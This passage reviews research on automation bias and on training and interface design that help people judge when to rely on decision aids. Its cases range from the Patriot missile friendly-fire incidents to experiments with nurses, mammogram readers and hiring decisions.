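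The inquiry found that training had contributed. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew was fully trained, but had practiced recognizing general types of threat instead of those they would meet in Iraq, and had not focused on false alarms. FlightGlobal, citing a US Central Command report, describes the crew as newly trained and says they were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

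Army researcher Hawley (2007) reviewed the two shootdowns in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* and reported that earlier tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. The Army did not include this fault in operator training or procedures, so operators lacked even the most basic training on the aid. Crews also practiced by repeating routine drills, and the Army often placed inexperienced people in key positions.

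According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of task training focused mainly on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air, including friendly aircraft.

Doctrine made it harder for the crew to act on any doubts they had. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defense at anything that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if an organization's procedures require people to trust a modern AI system too much, the resulting errors come from the organization rather than from the individual's bias.

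The software's criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado beginning its descent fit them. The inquiry thought narrower criteria, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have, would have been better. Display design is harder to assess. The Defense Science Board listed Patriot's displays among the features that poorly matched conditions in Iraq, but its public summary doesn't explain what was wrong with them, and the full report is classified.

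The crew also lacked information that training could not have replaced. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had only a radio link through a neighboring battery and no wider picture of the aircraft around them. One set of codes for identifying friendly aircraft was missing. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The inquiry concluded that a reply from its encrypted IFF would have prevented the shootdown.

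A working IFF would therefore have saved the Tornado even with the same crew, training and rules, and a crew that had learned to wait would probably have saved it despite the broken IFF. The accident happened only because several things failed at once, so it makes little sense to assign each failure a percentage of the blame. But it shows that missing training can be a cause of harm even when better information would also have prevented it.

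### The Navy's different approach

The US Navy's Aegis system also tracks threats and can fire on them automatically, but the Navy has traditionally given people a larger role. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army and Navy. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify an object, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

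Having a person approve each shot did not prevent every error by Patriot crews. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and an operator confirmed an engagement against an object the system had misidentified. A minute of human attention does little to catch such errors if the person has been taught to trust the machine and has no other source of information. The Navy's staffing provides more opportunities for someone to disagree.

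Greater human control has its own dangers. In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, but the crew relied too little on the system and reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of a possible attack.

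The brief presents the case as evidence that people trained to be skeptical of a system can still misread it. One of its main sources for that training is a Navy manual that warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and advises sailors to get more aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it can't show what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. It also tells sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct IFF response does not arrive, and a Patriot crew following that advice in 2003 would also have fired on the Tornado.

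The two services also do not provide a controlled comparison. They operate from different places, with different crews, sensors and missions, and a handful of famous accidents is not enough to estimate which approach makes fewer errors. The comparison does show that organizations can use similar technology in very different ways. Testing only the hardware of Patriot or Aegis would miss much of what determines whether the system shoots at the right object.

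### What the military should teach

Hawley's team recommended giving Patriot operators a more active role and building more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training. In its full report, as quoted by Hawley, the Board asked for practice on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", unlike the routine drills that crews had mastered.

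In April 2025, CSET recommended thorough training for operators of newer AI systems that support commanders' decisions. The training should cover what the system can and cannot do, and operators involved in lethal operations should pass an exam to qualify for their role. Units should obtain certification regularly, because software and conditions change. CSET also recommended that commanders specify when and where people may use a system, and that each unit have an officer who promotes knowledge of AI and records its errors.

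CSET bases this advice on a review of proposed uses and of the weaknesses of AI, not on trials of the recommended measures. The support for individual recommendations differs:

| Recommendation | Main support in the cases above | Experimental test of the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Teach operators the system's limits | Patriot crews did not learn of its known misclassifications | None; the West Point study did not vary training |
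| Examine and qualify operators | A fully trained Patriot crew had the wrong preparation | None |
| Certify units repeatedly | Patriot's role changed faster than its crews' training | None |
| Set conditions for use | Broad criteria and automatic operation did not suit Iraq | None |
| Record errors and pass them on | Test results did not reach Patriot operators | None |

These proposals may still be good despite the lack of experiments. Teaching people about a fault that testers have already found needs little further justification. Examinations and certificates are more doubtful, because they are useful only if they test the right things. For example, the Patriot crews that investigators later criticized would have passed an exam on the system's standard drills.

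Current Maven courses illustrate why the content of training matters. According to DVIDS, the Army offers a two-hour overview for senior leaders, a six-hour course for basic operators and a 40-hour course for people who build applications. The operator course DVIDS describes concentrated on maps and layers of data. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (DVIDS, 2026) reports that the 40-hour course taught instructors to import, transform and display data. These skills are necessary, but someone can build a good dashboard without knowing when the information on it is likely to be wrong. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that included evaluating an AI's output critically, and planted errors still misled many of them.

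In its existing courses, the Army could randomly assign half of each operator class to spend an hour on cases in which Maven mislabels an object. It could then test everyone under time pressure on the same mix of correct and incorrect labels to see whether the training helps. The test would have to include many more friendly and harmless objects than enemy ones, as there were in Iraq, and count both the correct warnings that operators rejected and the false ones they accepted.

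## Teaching people when to rely on an aid

Many people in the experiments so far misjudged whether to follow an aid or decide alone, even when they knew how accurate the aid was. Researchers have tried to teach this judgment through compulsory practice, worked cases, written descriptions, feedback and warnings. Most of the experiments below compare people who were prepared in different ways, which the trials with trained doctors in Pakistan did not do. However, these experiments are shorter than those trials and use simpler tasks.

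### Compulsory practice

People who can choose when to switch on an aid often choose badly, and they tend to decide before they have enough evidence. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tested whether requiring good habits at first would improve people's later choices. Participants collected evidence about the movement patterns of ships with a machine-learning aid. At first they had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid, and then they decided for themselves how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

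Once they were free to choose, participants collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required, but they still did better than on trials without the aid. The researchers conclude that early experience with good strategies can improve later decisions, and that even short training may be enough.

However, the comparison with unaided trials doesn't isolate the effect of the training. Participants may have improved because they had an aid, because they had practiced using it properly, or both. Comparing them with a group that could use the same aid freely from the start would show how much the compulsory phase added. The abstract gives no figure for the improvement and mentions no later test. A test a month later would be useful, since participants partly abandoned the required habits as soon as they could.

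### Cases where the aid succeeds and fails

Compulsory practice teaches people to use an aid more, which is unhelpful when the aid is wrong. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tried to teach people when to rely on one. They asked 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, each with a sentence removed to make the task harder. Workers could type an answer or let an AI answer for them. The AI was simulated and was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer, music or politics, and always wrong on the others, so there was a simple rule to learn for each topic.

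To choose the lessons, the method uses past cases for which the designer knows the right answer and how well people and the AI do. It labels each case by whether the person or the AI should decide it. It assumes that a person facing a new case remembers similar cases from the lessons and does what was best in those, or follows old habits if they remember none. A program evaluates every candidate teaching case, along with a surrounding area of similar cases, and picks the one that would prevent the most errors. It repeats the calculation for the next lesson, allowing for what the person has already learned.

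For example, suppose people never use the AI, and the past cases include 20 soccer questions and 10 film questions, all of which the AI gets right. If people get 60% of the soccer questions and 40% of the film questions right, a soccer lesson prevents 8 errors and a film lesson prevents 6, so soccer comes first. The area around a teaching case should be large enough to be useful without mixing cases where people should rely on the AI with cases where they should rely on themselves. Mozannar and colleagues prove that this step-by-step selection achieves almost two-thirds of the error reduction of the best set of lessons of the same size, provided that people learn as the model assumes and no area is mixed.

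Each of the nine lessons had four steps. The worker answered a question, then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI would have been wise. The worker next saw two examples, one inside the area and one at its edge for which the opposite choice was best, along with ten words typical of the area. Finally, the worker wrote down a rule, which they could consult during the 15-question test.

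The researchers randomly assigned 50 workers to these lessons, 50 to lessons chosen by an older method and 50 to no lessons. The untaught group had an advantage because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Scores from 0 to 100 measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Group (Mozannar, 2021) | Overall score | Score when the AI answered | Score when the worker answered |
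|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 57.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| Lessons, all 50 workers | 58.2 | 50.7 | 67.6 |
| Lessons, 25 who wrote accurate rules | 62.8 | 53.4 | 73.9 |
| Lessons, 25 who did not | 53.5 | 50.0 | 60.6 |

Overall, the taught and untaught groups did equally well. Given the margins of error, teaching could have raised scores by up to about five points, and the taught group had less information during the test. Workers who had the older kind of lessons scored 52.9.

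The gap between 62.8 and 53.5 may not show that learning the right rules improved scores, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to learn them. They read the workers' rules afterward and divided the group by the quality of those rules. Careful readers are more likely to work out that the AI is good at soccer, and also more likely to answer questions about a passage correctly, with or without lessons. The untaught group presumably contained both careful and careless readers, and it averaged 57.6. If accurate rules had raised the first half's scores by five points, the lessons must also have lowered the other half's by four. Wrong rules could have done that, but differences in ability explain the figures at least as well. A fair test would be to give accurate rules to a random half of the workers.

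The AI was completely right or completely wrong on each topic, so workers' scores on the questions they let it answer are roughly the share it got right. Workers who pressed the button at random would have scored about 47 on these questions, and those with accurate rules scored only 53. They had written down where the AI fails but still let it answer many questions on those topics. Someone who scored 58 alone and applied the rules perfectly would have scored about 78 overall.

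The lessons may also have been poorly chosen. In simulations, teaching brought a learner to within 6 percentage points of the ideal when the program was given the learner's accuracy on each kind of case. Without that information, the gap was 13 points, not much better than the 17 points with no lessons. The program had no such information about the online workers.

### Giving people the rules

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write the rules, because only half the workers had found the right ones themselves. The new lessons drew on data about how people had done the task with and without the AI. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs with help from a real image-recognition system. Those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2%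 for those who had the AI but no lessons, a statistically significant difference.

A third group practiced with feedback on cases chosen by another method, without any explanation of the wider pattern, and scored 80.4%. Only the full lessons were significantly better than no lessons, so Mozannar and colleagues argue that the rules did more than make people familiar with the task. But the 2.2-point difference between the two kinds of lessons could easily be due to chance, and practice with feedback might account for much of the benefit.

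On multiple-choice exam questions, the lessons made no difference, with 74.4% correct after them and 75.0% without. The AI answered 73% of these questions correctly, compared with 53% for people alone, and its one-sentence explanations sometimes showed uncertainty. The researchers suggest that people therefore needed less teaching about when to trust it. Both of Mozannar's studies tested people straight after the lessons, so they don't show how long people remember or apply what they learned.

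### A document or a practice round

An organization that lacks the data for tailored lessons can still hand out a manual or let people try the aid. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared these options in a study of 60 people from a university, nearly all of whom regularly played video games. Each participant flew an aircraft in a simulated surveillance mission alongside a second aircraft controlled by a program, the agent. The pair had to identify targets and the weapons of hostile ones. Identifying a weapon required flying within its range, so it made sense to send the agent, whose aircraft could survive more damage.

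Twenty people read a six-page document about the agent's decision rules, strengths and weaknesses. Another 20 had a practice round with the agent. The control group practiced without it and learned only which commands it accepted. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

Both prepared groups sent the agent to identify weapons more often than the control group did, especially in the first two rounds. By the last two rounds, the groups' strategies had become similar, so the preparation gave people a head start of about eight minutes of play. Scores were about the same, averaging 1,287 points per round with the document, 1,295 with the practice round and 1,275 with neither.

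Readers of the document adopted the strategy fastest, and many took it to an extreme by leaving all the dangerous work to the agent. This earned them about 1,300 points, with 600 for identifying every target and 700 for keeping their own aircraft undamaged. Players could score more by finishing early, but to do so they had to identify some weapons themselves, and many who tried lost more points through damage than they gained. Bowers and colleagues conclude that the document made people too cautious to reach the highest scores.

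The evidence for that is weak. Scores varied less among the readers, with a standard deviation of 140 against 236 in the control group and 253 in the practice group, but the difference was not significant. The readers also had the highest average score in the final round. An organization may want steady caution where losing an aircraft matters more than finishing early.

People used the practice round to try the agent's automatic mode. Six participants in the other two groups avoided that mode because they didn't understand it and wouldn't risk experimenting during a mission. However, the practice group understood less about how the agent worked and reported more effort and frustration. Eight readers of the document said they needed a round or two before they could use what they had read, and most participants found the agent's two formulas for setting priorities too complicated to help.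 Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation, but they did not test the combination.

### Feedback on the user's own accuracy

The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues ignored good advice mainly because they overrated their own research. An obvious remedy is to tell people how accurate they are. This is most useful when the user and the aid have different strengths, as in the experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022). Students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could ask for a suggestion from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Alone, they were about 95% accurate on easy displays but close to guessing on hard ones, so the best strategy was to ask for help with every hard display and no easy ones.

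In one experiment with 162 students, some practiced only on easy displays and others also practiced on 80 hard ones. Practice on hard displays didn't make students better at seeing the motion, but failing at them seems to have taught students when they needed help. In a later test of 480 displays, these students asked for help on 40% of the hard displays, compared with 30% for those who had practiced only on easy ones. Both groups asked for help on 8% of the easy displays.

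Half the students also saw a summary of their accuracy after each block of 80 displays. On average, the summaries had no effect on how often students asked for help. Among students who had practiced only on easy displays, those who saw the summaries asked for help 15% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Liang and colleagues suggest that these students may have been watching for improvement in their own scores instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

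In the next experiment, all 65 students saw the algorithm's accuracy beside their own. Half also read that they could get 70% of the hard displays right by using the algorithm, and learned after each block how much this would have changed their score. This half got 65% of hard displays right, compared with 63% for the rest, and asked for help 56% of the time, compared with 47%, but neither difference was significant. Students given the advice passed a 65% target in more blocks (4.2 of six, compared with 3.3), but this comparison seems to cover only the 50 students who had already earned a bonus by passing it twice. Several students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and more information won't help someone who understands the best strategy but would rather win without it.

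Telling people after each decision whether they were right has had clearer results, at least with a good aid. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort intact products from faulty ones. Working alone, they had a d′ of about 1.8, equivalent to 81% correct. They then worked with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Everyone received feedback while practicing on 80 products, and half the students continued to receive it for the next 200.

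| Aid (Wiczorek and Meyer) | d′ with continued feedback | d′ after feedback stopped | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% reliable | 2.48 | 2.00 | 89% and 84% |
| 70% reliable | 1.61 | 1.60 | 79% in both groups |

With the better aid, only students who continued to receive feedback did reliably better than people working alone. The others had received the same 80 practice trials with feedback, but these were evidently not enough to establish good habits that lasted through the next 200 trials.

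Students were less accurate with the poorer aid than they had been alone, and feedback didn't help. Tiredness could have contributed to the drop, because everyone worked alone first. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people feel they ought to give some weight to both their own judgment and the aid, which leads them to follow a poor aid too often and a good one not often enough. If so, it would help to tell people explicitly that they may ignore the aid or leave a case to it entirely.

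### Warnings and courses about bias

A warning takes less effort than any of these methods. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings on a fictional diagnosis that people could make well by themselves, by checking whether a picture had more dark or light cells. The simulated AI repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants classified 60 samples with its help and then 25 alone, which showed whether they had started making that mistake themselves.

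In the first experiment, 175 students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Students told the error rate were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, and less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes after it was removed, even though the two percentages mean the same thing. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also made participants less likely to copy the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, participants who received a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

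Longer instruction about common errors has had mixed results. ScienceBlog's *Research could help military leaders make better decisions under pressure*, a release from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, describes experiments in which students, mostly officer trainees, searched an inbox of messages, maps, photographs and recordings for events such as sniper fire. They had an average of 20 seconds per item, plus a minute to report. The researchers included material meant to prompt seven common errors, including giving extra weight to several reports from the same source, a form of correlation neglect.

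In one experiment, half the students learned to spot the conditions that lead to these errors. When they were given discredited information, 48% of the trained students recognized the problem, compared with 18% of the others. For conclusions drawn from very small samples, the figures were 50% and 11%. Trained students noticed that something was wrong but couldn't identify which error it was.

In *Training for Rapid Interpretation of Voluminous Multimodal Data*, their later report on four experiments, Blunt, Stanley and Folds (2008) state that recognizing more traps did not lead to better performance, and that individuals with the specialized training did no better than a control group. Just alerting people to the presence of traps reduced false reports. Trained teams made the fewest false reports but also found the fewest real incidents, though the researchers could not tell whether the training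 or the alert was responsible. Both counts would fall if people simply demanded more evidence before reporting anything, without getting better at telling real incidents from false ones. The students also had no aid recommending an answer, so the experiments tested training in the task itself.

Courses in AI literacy raise a similar problem, because an employer can't tell from a better score on a literacy scale whether someone will reject bad advice. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned about language models by playing the role of a model being trained. They scored higher than a control group on an AI-literacy scale, 55.2 against 51.4, but no higher on the items about recognizing persuasion by AI.

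### What to put in a course

A course on an aid should begin by measuring how well students do the job alone on different kinds of case, including hard ones. Students need to discover their weak spots, as those who practiced on the hard dot displays did. The course's designers need the same data to choose lessons, because it may be better to leave a case to the aid, even one it often gets wrong, if people get it wrong more often.

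Students then need a short description of the aid. In the traffic-light study, everyone received a "human-AI card" listing the AI's inputs and outputs, its training data, the average accuracy of the AI and of people, and where the AI's accuracy is unusual. The card showed, for example, that the AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights but only 62% of those with one to four. A card for radiologists should also identify which of the aid's evidence they have probably already seen. Formulas are worth including only if they help users predict what the aid will do.

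Most of the course should consist of cases, because people who know a rule may not apply it. In the mine-detection experiment reported in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, the experimenter introduced the aid by showing sonar images of a mine it had found, a mine it had missed, a false alarm and a harmless object it had correctly ignored. After seeing examples like these, students could try to state the pattern, then see the correct rule and apply it to new cases with feedback. Feedback should continue on the job wherever the right answer eventually becomes known.

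No experiment here has tested this whole package, and parts of it may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Testing the course with right and wrong advice

In a randomized test of such a course, the comparison group should spend as much time on ordinary practice with the aid. Otherwise, a gain might come from familiarity alone. Everyone would then judge new cases, some of them with wrong advice, because experienced and inexperienced radiologists differed on such cases in the mammogram study.

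Wrong advice alone is not enough either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) scores people's responses to correct and wrong advice separately. A course that mainly makes people suspicious can help them overrule wrong advice while lowering accuracy overall. Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no decisions and an aid that is right in 80 of them:

| Outcome | Without the course | With the course |
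|---|---|---|
| Follow correct advice | 76 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Overrule wrong advice | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

On a test that used only wrong advice, success would rise from 40% to 75%, even though accuracy over all the cases falls by three points. If the aid were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, the course would lower accuracy from about 92% to 82%. Researchers may need to plant extra errors to have enough to measure, but they should recalculate the results for the error rate users will face at work. They should also count the most harmful mistakes separately, because a course that lowers accuracy by three points could still be worthwhile if it prevents attacks on friendly aircraft.

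Finally, the test should be repeated after several weeks of normal use. Most of the researchers above tested people within minutes of teaching them. At work, people forget rules over time, and a software update can make a rule wrong even if people remember it.

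## Nurses, mammogram readers and hiring decisions: what the interface shows and when

Employers have to retrain people whenever an aid changes, but a new interface reaches every user at once. Designers can show the reasons for an aid's advice, state its accuracy, delay the advice until the user has studied the case, or withhold some of it. Researchers have tested all four changes, and some made decisions worse.

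### Ten patients and four displays

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe an experiment they published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They did well if they rated their concern high for patients who had an emergency and lower for the rest.

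The researchers compared four displays. The first had no AI. The second showed an AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. The third showed the patient's vital signs with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and the fourth combined the estimate with the annotations.

When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. These are relative changes in a score based on the concern ratings, not percentage points of accuracy. The score can fall by more than 100% because it reflects a gap between two ratings, which can become negative. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3. A 60% improvement would widen the gap to 4.8. A 110% decline would change it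 to −0.3, meaning that the nurse is slightly more concerned about the other patients than about the emergencies.

The percentages could instead describe the size of participants' errors, in which case the worst predictions roughly doubled those errors. Morey and colleagues' article doesn't give the formula, but it reports that participants with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, which fits a gap that disappears or changes sign.

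Both figures come from the extremes of the AI's performance, so neither is its average effect. If every prediction were of either the best or the worst kind, and both percentages applied to the same starting score, the tool would do more harm than good once somewhere between 31% and 41% of its predictions were misleading. Below that point, it would raise average performance but still fail badly with some patients.

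When shown a misleading AI prediction, participants got cases wrong that nurses handled easily by themselves. The AI struggled with these cases, which is why it and the nurses had looked like a good match before the experiment. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and annotations alone both helped and hurt in similar but weaker ways. The annotations also came from AI, so they may have drawn attention to the wrong data in the same cases.

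Morey and colleagues think participants were still trying but could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Their experiment did not vary training, and 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether experience helps.

### Testing the person and the aid together

The nursing study applied Joint Activity Testing, a method Morey and colleagues developed for evaluating aids before an organization adopts them. Testers choose cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the AI does well, some where it is mediocre and some where it fails. People judge the cases with and without the AI, and the testers report the results for each level of AI performance separately. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from the study: evaluating people and AI together, and covering the full range from strong to weak AI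 performance.

The method is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored cases, and choosing the cases and analyzing the results takes expertise. It also doesn't show how often each kind of case will occur at work, which a hospital would need to know to decide whether an aid that helps with most patients and harms a few is worth having. Morey and colleagues warn against just fixing each failure found in a test, because no test finds every failure and a fix can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help professionals recognize and recover from unexpected failures.

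### Telling mammogram readers how accurate the aid is

Telling nurses how often the AI is wrong might help if they can't tell which predictions are wrong. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this kind of disclosure on 645 people recruited online. Participants first saw examples and practiced until they were right more than 70% of the time. They then looked for cancer in 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained it.

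For most participants, an aid drew a red box on some of the images. Depending on the group, it boxed the cancer in 33%, 67% or 83% of the images that contained one. Half the groups read their figure beforehand, in a sentence such as "the CAD cue [red box] will highlight the cancer 83% of the time". A smaller control group of 44 people worked without an aid.

Participants missed fewer cancers with the better aids, and telling them the figure did not affect how many they missed. But those who knew the figure raised more false alarms with the 33% and 67% aids, though not with the 83% aid. Across all three aids, they were also worse at telling images with cancer from images without.

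"Impairs" in the paper's title refers to a comparison with people who used the same aid without knowing its accuracy. None of the groups that knew the accuracy did significantly worse than the control group on any measure, and those with the 83% aid had a higher d′. Disclosure therefore seems to have reduced the aids' benefit without making people perform worse than they would have alone. The effects were small, and the evidence for the 33% aid was weak.

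Kunar and colleagues suggest in the paper's abstract that transparency may lead to too much trust. A Psychonomic Society summary, *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, quotes them as saying that it led to over-reliance. That explanation fits the results badly, because people who learn that an aid finds only a third of cancers have little reason to trust it more, and disclosure did no measurable harm with the aid that sounded most trustworthy.

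The paper also offers the opposite explanation, that people stopped using the weaker aids once they knew how inaccurate those aids were. This fits better, because their false alarms then matched those of people with no aid. They may have given up useful information. With the 33% aid, 141 of the 145 images without a box (97%) were free of cancer, compared with 94% of all the images. People who didn't know the aid's accuracy may have been mildly reassured by a missing box, while those who did know may have disregarded it. The researchers did not measure trust, so they could not decide between the two explanations.

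The disclosed figure was also of limited use for interpreting a box. Every aid put a box on 47 of the 188 images without cancer, so most boxes were wrong even with the best one:

| Share of cancers the aid boxed | Boxes on a cancer | All boxes | Chance that a box marked a cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 4 | 55 | 7% |
| 67% | 8 | 57 | 14% |
| 83% | 10 | 58 | 17% |

To decide whether to believe a box, participants needed the figure in the last column, but they were given the one in the first. The experiment is therefore evidence against disclosing that one figure to people with a few minutes' training. The effect might have been different if participants had been told that about one box in six marks a cancer, or if the first-column figure had been given to radiologists, who know how rare cancer is in screening.

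### Wording and timing

How an aid is described can matter as well as the figures disclosed about it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites earlier work in which people who were told that an aid was more fallible searched more thoroughly and relied on it less when it was wrong. The disclosed figures produced no such benefit, since people who knew that an aid missed two-thirds of cancers missed just as many themselves.

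Changing when the marks appear has worked better. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) compared marks shown with the mammogram to marks shown only after participants had searched it themselves. People who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. When users search first, they gather their own evidence before the aid can influence where they look. The order may matter less when people are not searching an image. The doctors in Everett's trial benefited from AI whether they consulted it before or after forming an opinion.

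In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could choose whether to see the marks, and few chose to. An aid shown only on request neither misleads nor helps people who never ask for it.

### Explanations that users can check

The nurses' annotations pointed to relevant data without showing how the AI had reached its estimate. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested a display that showed the calculation. In their experiment, 142 students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 120 missions. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and each mission weighted these qualities differently. Obstacles such as traffic could change a vehicle's scores only if they lay on its route.

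All the students made half their decisions with the system's recommendations and half without them. They were right 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. The recommendations themselves were right 82.5% of the time, so the students and the system together did better than either did alone. The students also decided slightly faster with recommendations, taking 16.1 seconds instead of 17.4.

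The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three displays. The plainest showed only the map and the basic figures. The second added bars for each vehicle's final scores. The third also placed a symbol above each bar for every obstacle the system had counted, and showed its arithmetic. If the system had overlooked traffic on a vehicle's route, the traffic symbol was missing, and a student could spot the mistake by comparing the bars with the map.

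With recommendations, students who had either kind of extra information were right 91% of the time, significantly more often than those with the plain display. Without recommendations, the extra information did not significantly affect accuracy. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that it helped only alongside recommendations. Their data don't establish this, because the benefits with and without recommendations did not differ reliably when compared directly (p = 0.28).

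The most detailed display was also quicker to use than the second one, with correct decisions taking 15.7 seconds instead of 19.9, and students found it less demanding. More information slowed down users of the dense ship-routing display, but here it saved students from working out where each score came from. Students with the plain display were fastest, at 14.2 seconds.

Recommendations may have made students less careful. Their judgments of whether the system's information was accurate were correct in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was reliable but tiny, and students still made better vehicle choices with recommendations.

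These students had 35 minutes of training, including 20 practice missions, and learned after every decision whether they and the system had been right. The experiment therefore shows that good explanations can help trained users who get constant feedback. It had no untrained group, so some of the display's success may be due to the training.

### An explanation that added little

Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found no such benefit from explanations. Their 126 online participants moved a ship around a screen and watched six others respond. One of the six either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. About a quarter of all ships' moves were random, so participants had to watch many moves before naming the hostile ship and its behavior.

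After eight rounds alone, participants played 16 more with an aid that highlighted the most likely ship in yellow from the sixth move onward. Half of them also saw a one-sentence reason, for example that the highlighted ship had shadowed theirs in 13 of the previous 15 moves. The aid raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to 75%, and people needed fewer moves to decide. But the aid highlighted the right ship 87% of the time, so participants could have gained more from it.

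Participants agreed with the aid in 87% of all rounds and in 71% of the rounds when it was wrong. In 100 rounds, they therefore followed about 9 of its 13 wrong choices and rejected about 9 of its 87 correct ones. Some of the remaining shortfall arose because participants picked the right ship but named the wrong behavior, which the highlight alone did nothing to prevent.

The explanations raised trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale. They had no reliable effect on accuracy, the number of moves or how often people followed wrong advice. Participants seemed to read them, because they paused longer when the first one appeared.

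The explanation probably helped little because participants could already see most of what it told them. Those who picked the right ship also named its behavior correctly 93% of the time, with or without an explanation. Choosing between ships was harder. A comparison with the second most suspicious ship might have helped, since 13 matching moves out of 15 means much less if another ship has 12. Patton and colleagues also suggest that keeping track of six ships left people with too little attention to use the text.

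Participants worked without the aid in the last two rounds and did worse than they had before they first used it. Two rounds are a brief test, but they provide no evidence that people learned the task by watching the aid do it. Participants who had seen explanations were right 50% of the time, compared with 39% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Advice aimed at what the user doesn't know

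All the aids described so far were designed to give the most accurate answer and leave the user to decide what to do with it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026), McLaughlin and Spiess instead designed recommendations around what the user already knew.

In their online experiment, 1,083 people each made hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. Whether an applicant was good depended on the combination of role and personality type. Participants saw only the role, and the algorithm saw only the personality type, labeled A to E. A chart that everyone could consult showed which combinations were good. All the engineers were good, along with 60% of the applicants for sales and 40% of those for communications. A perfect reasoner who knew only the role, or only the personality type, would have been right 76% of the time.

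The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four algorithms or to none.

| Algorithm (McLaughlin and Spiess) | Advises hiring | Advises against hiring | Gives no advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | All types | 69.5% |
| Predictive | B, C, D, E | A | – | 76.2% |
| Complementary | B, C, D | A, E | – | 81.6% |
| Triage | D, E | A | B, C | 78.8% |
| Complementary triage | D | A, E | B, C | 80.1% |

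The predictive algorithm recommends hiring an applicant if at least half of all applicants of the same type are good. This is the best rule for an algorithm that decides alone, and it is how designers usually build recommendations. Type E meets this threshold because of its engineers, but participants already knew that all of those engineers were good, so they didn't need help with them.

The complementary algorithm leaves engineers out of its calculation. Fewer than half of the type E applicants for sales and communications are good, so it recommends against hiring anyone of that type. This recommendation is wrong for a type E engineer, and the design relies on the participant to overrule it. A participant who followed every recommendation would do worse with this algorithm than with the predictive one.

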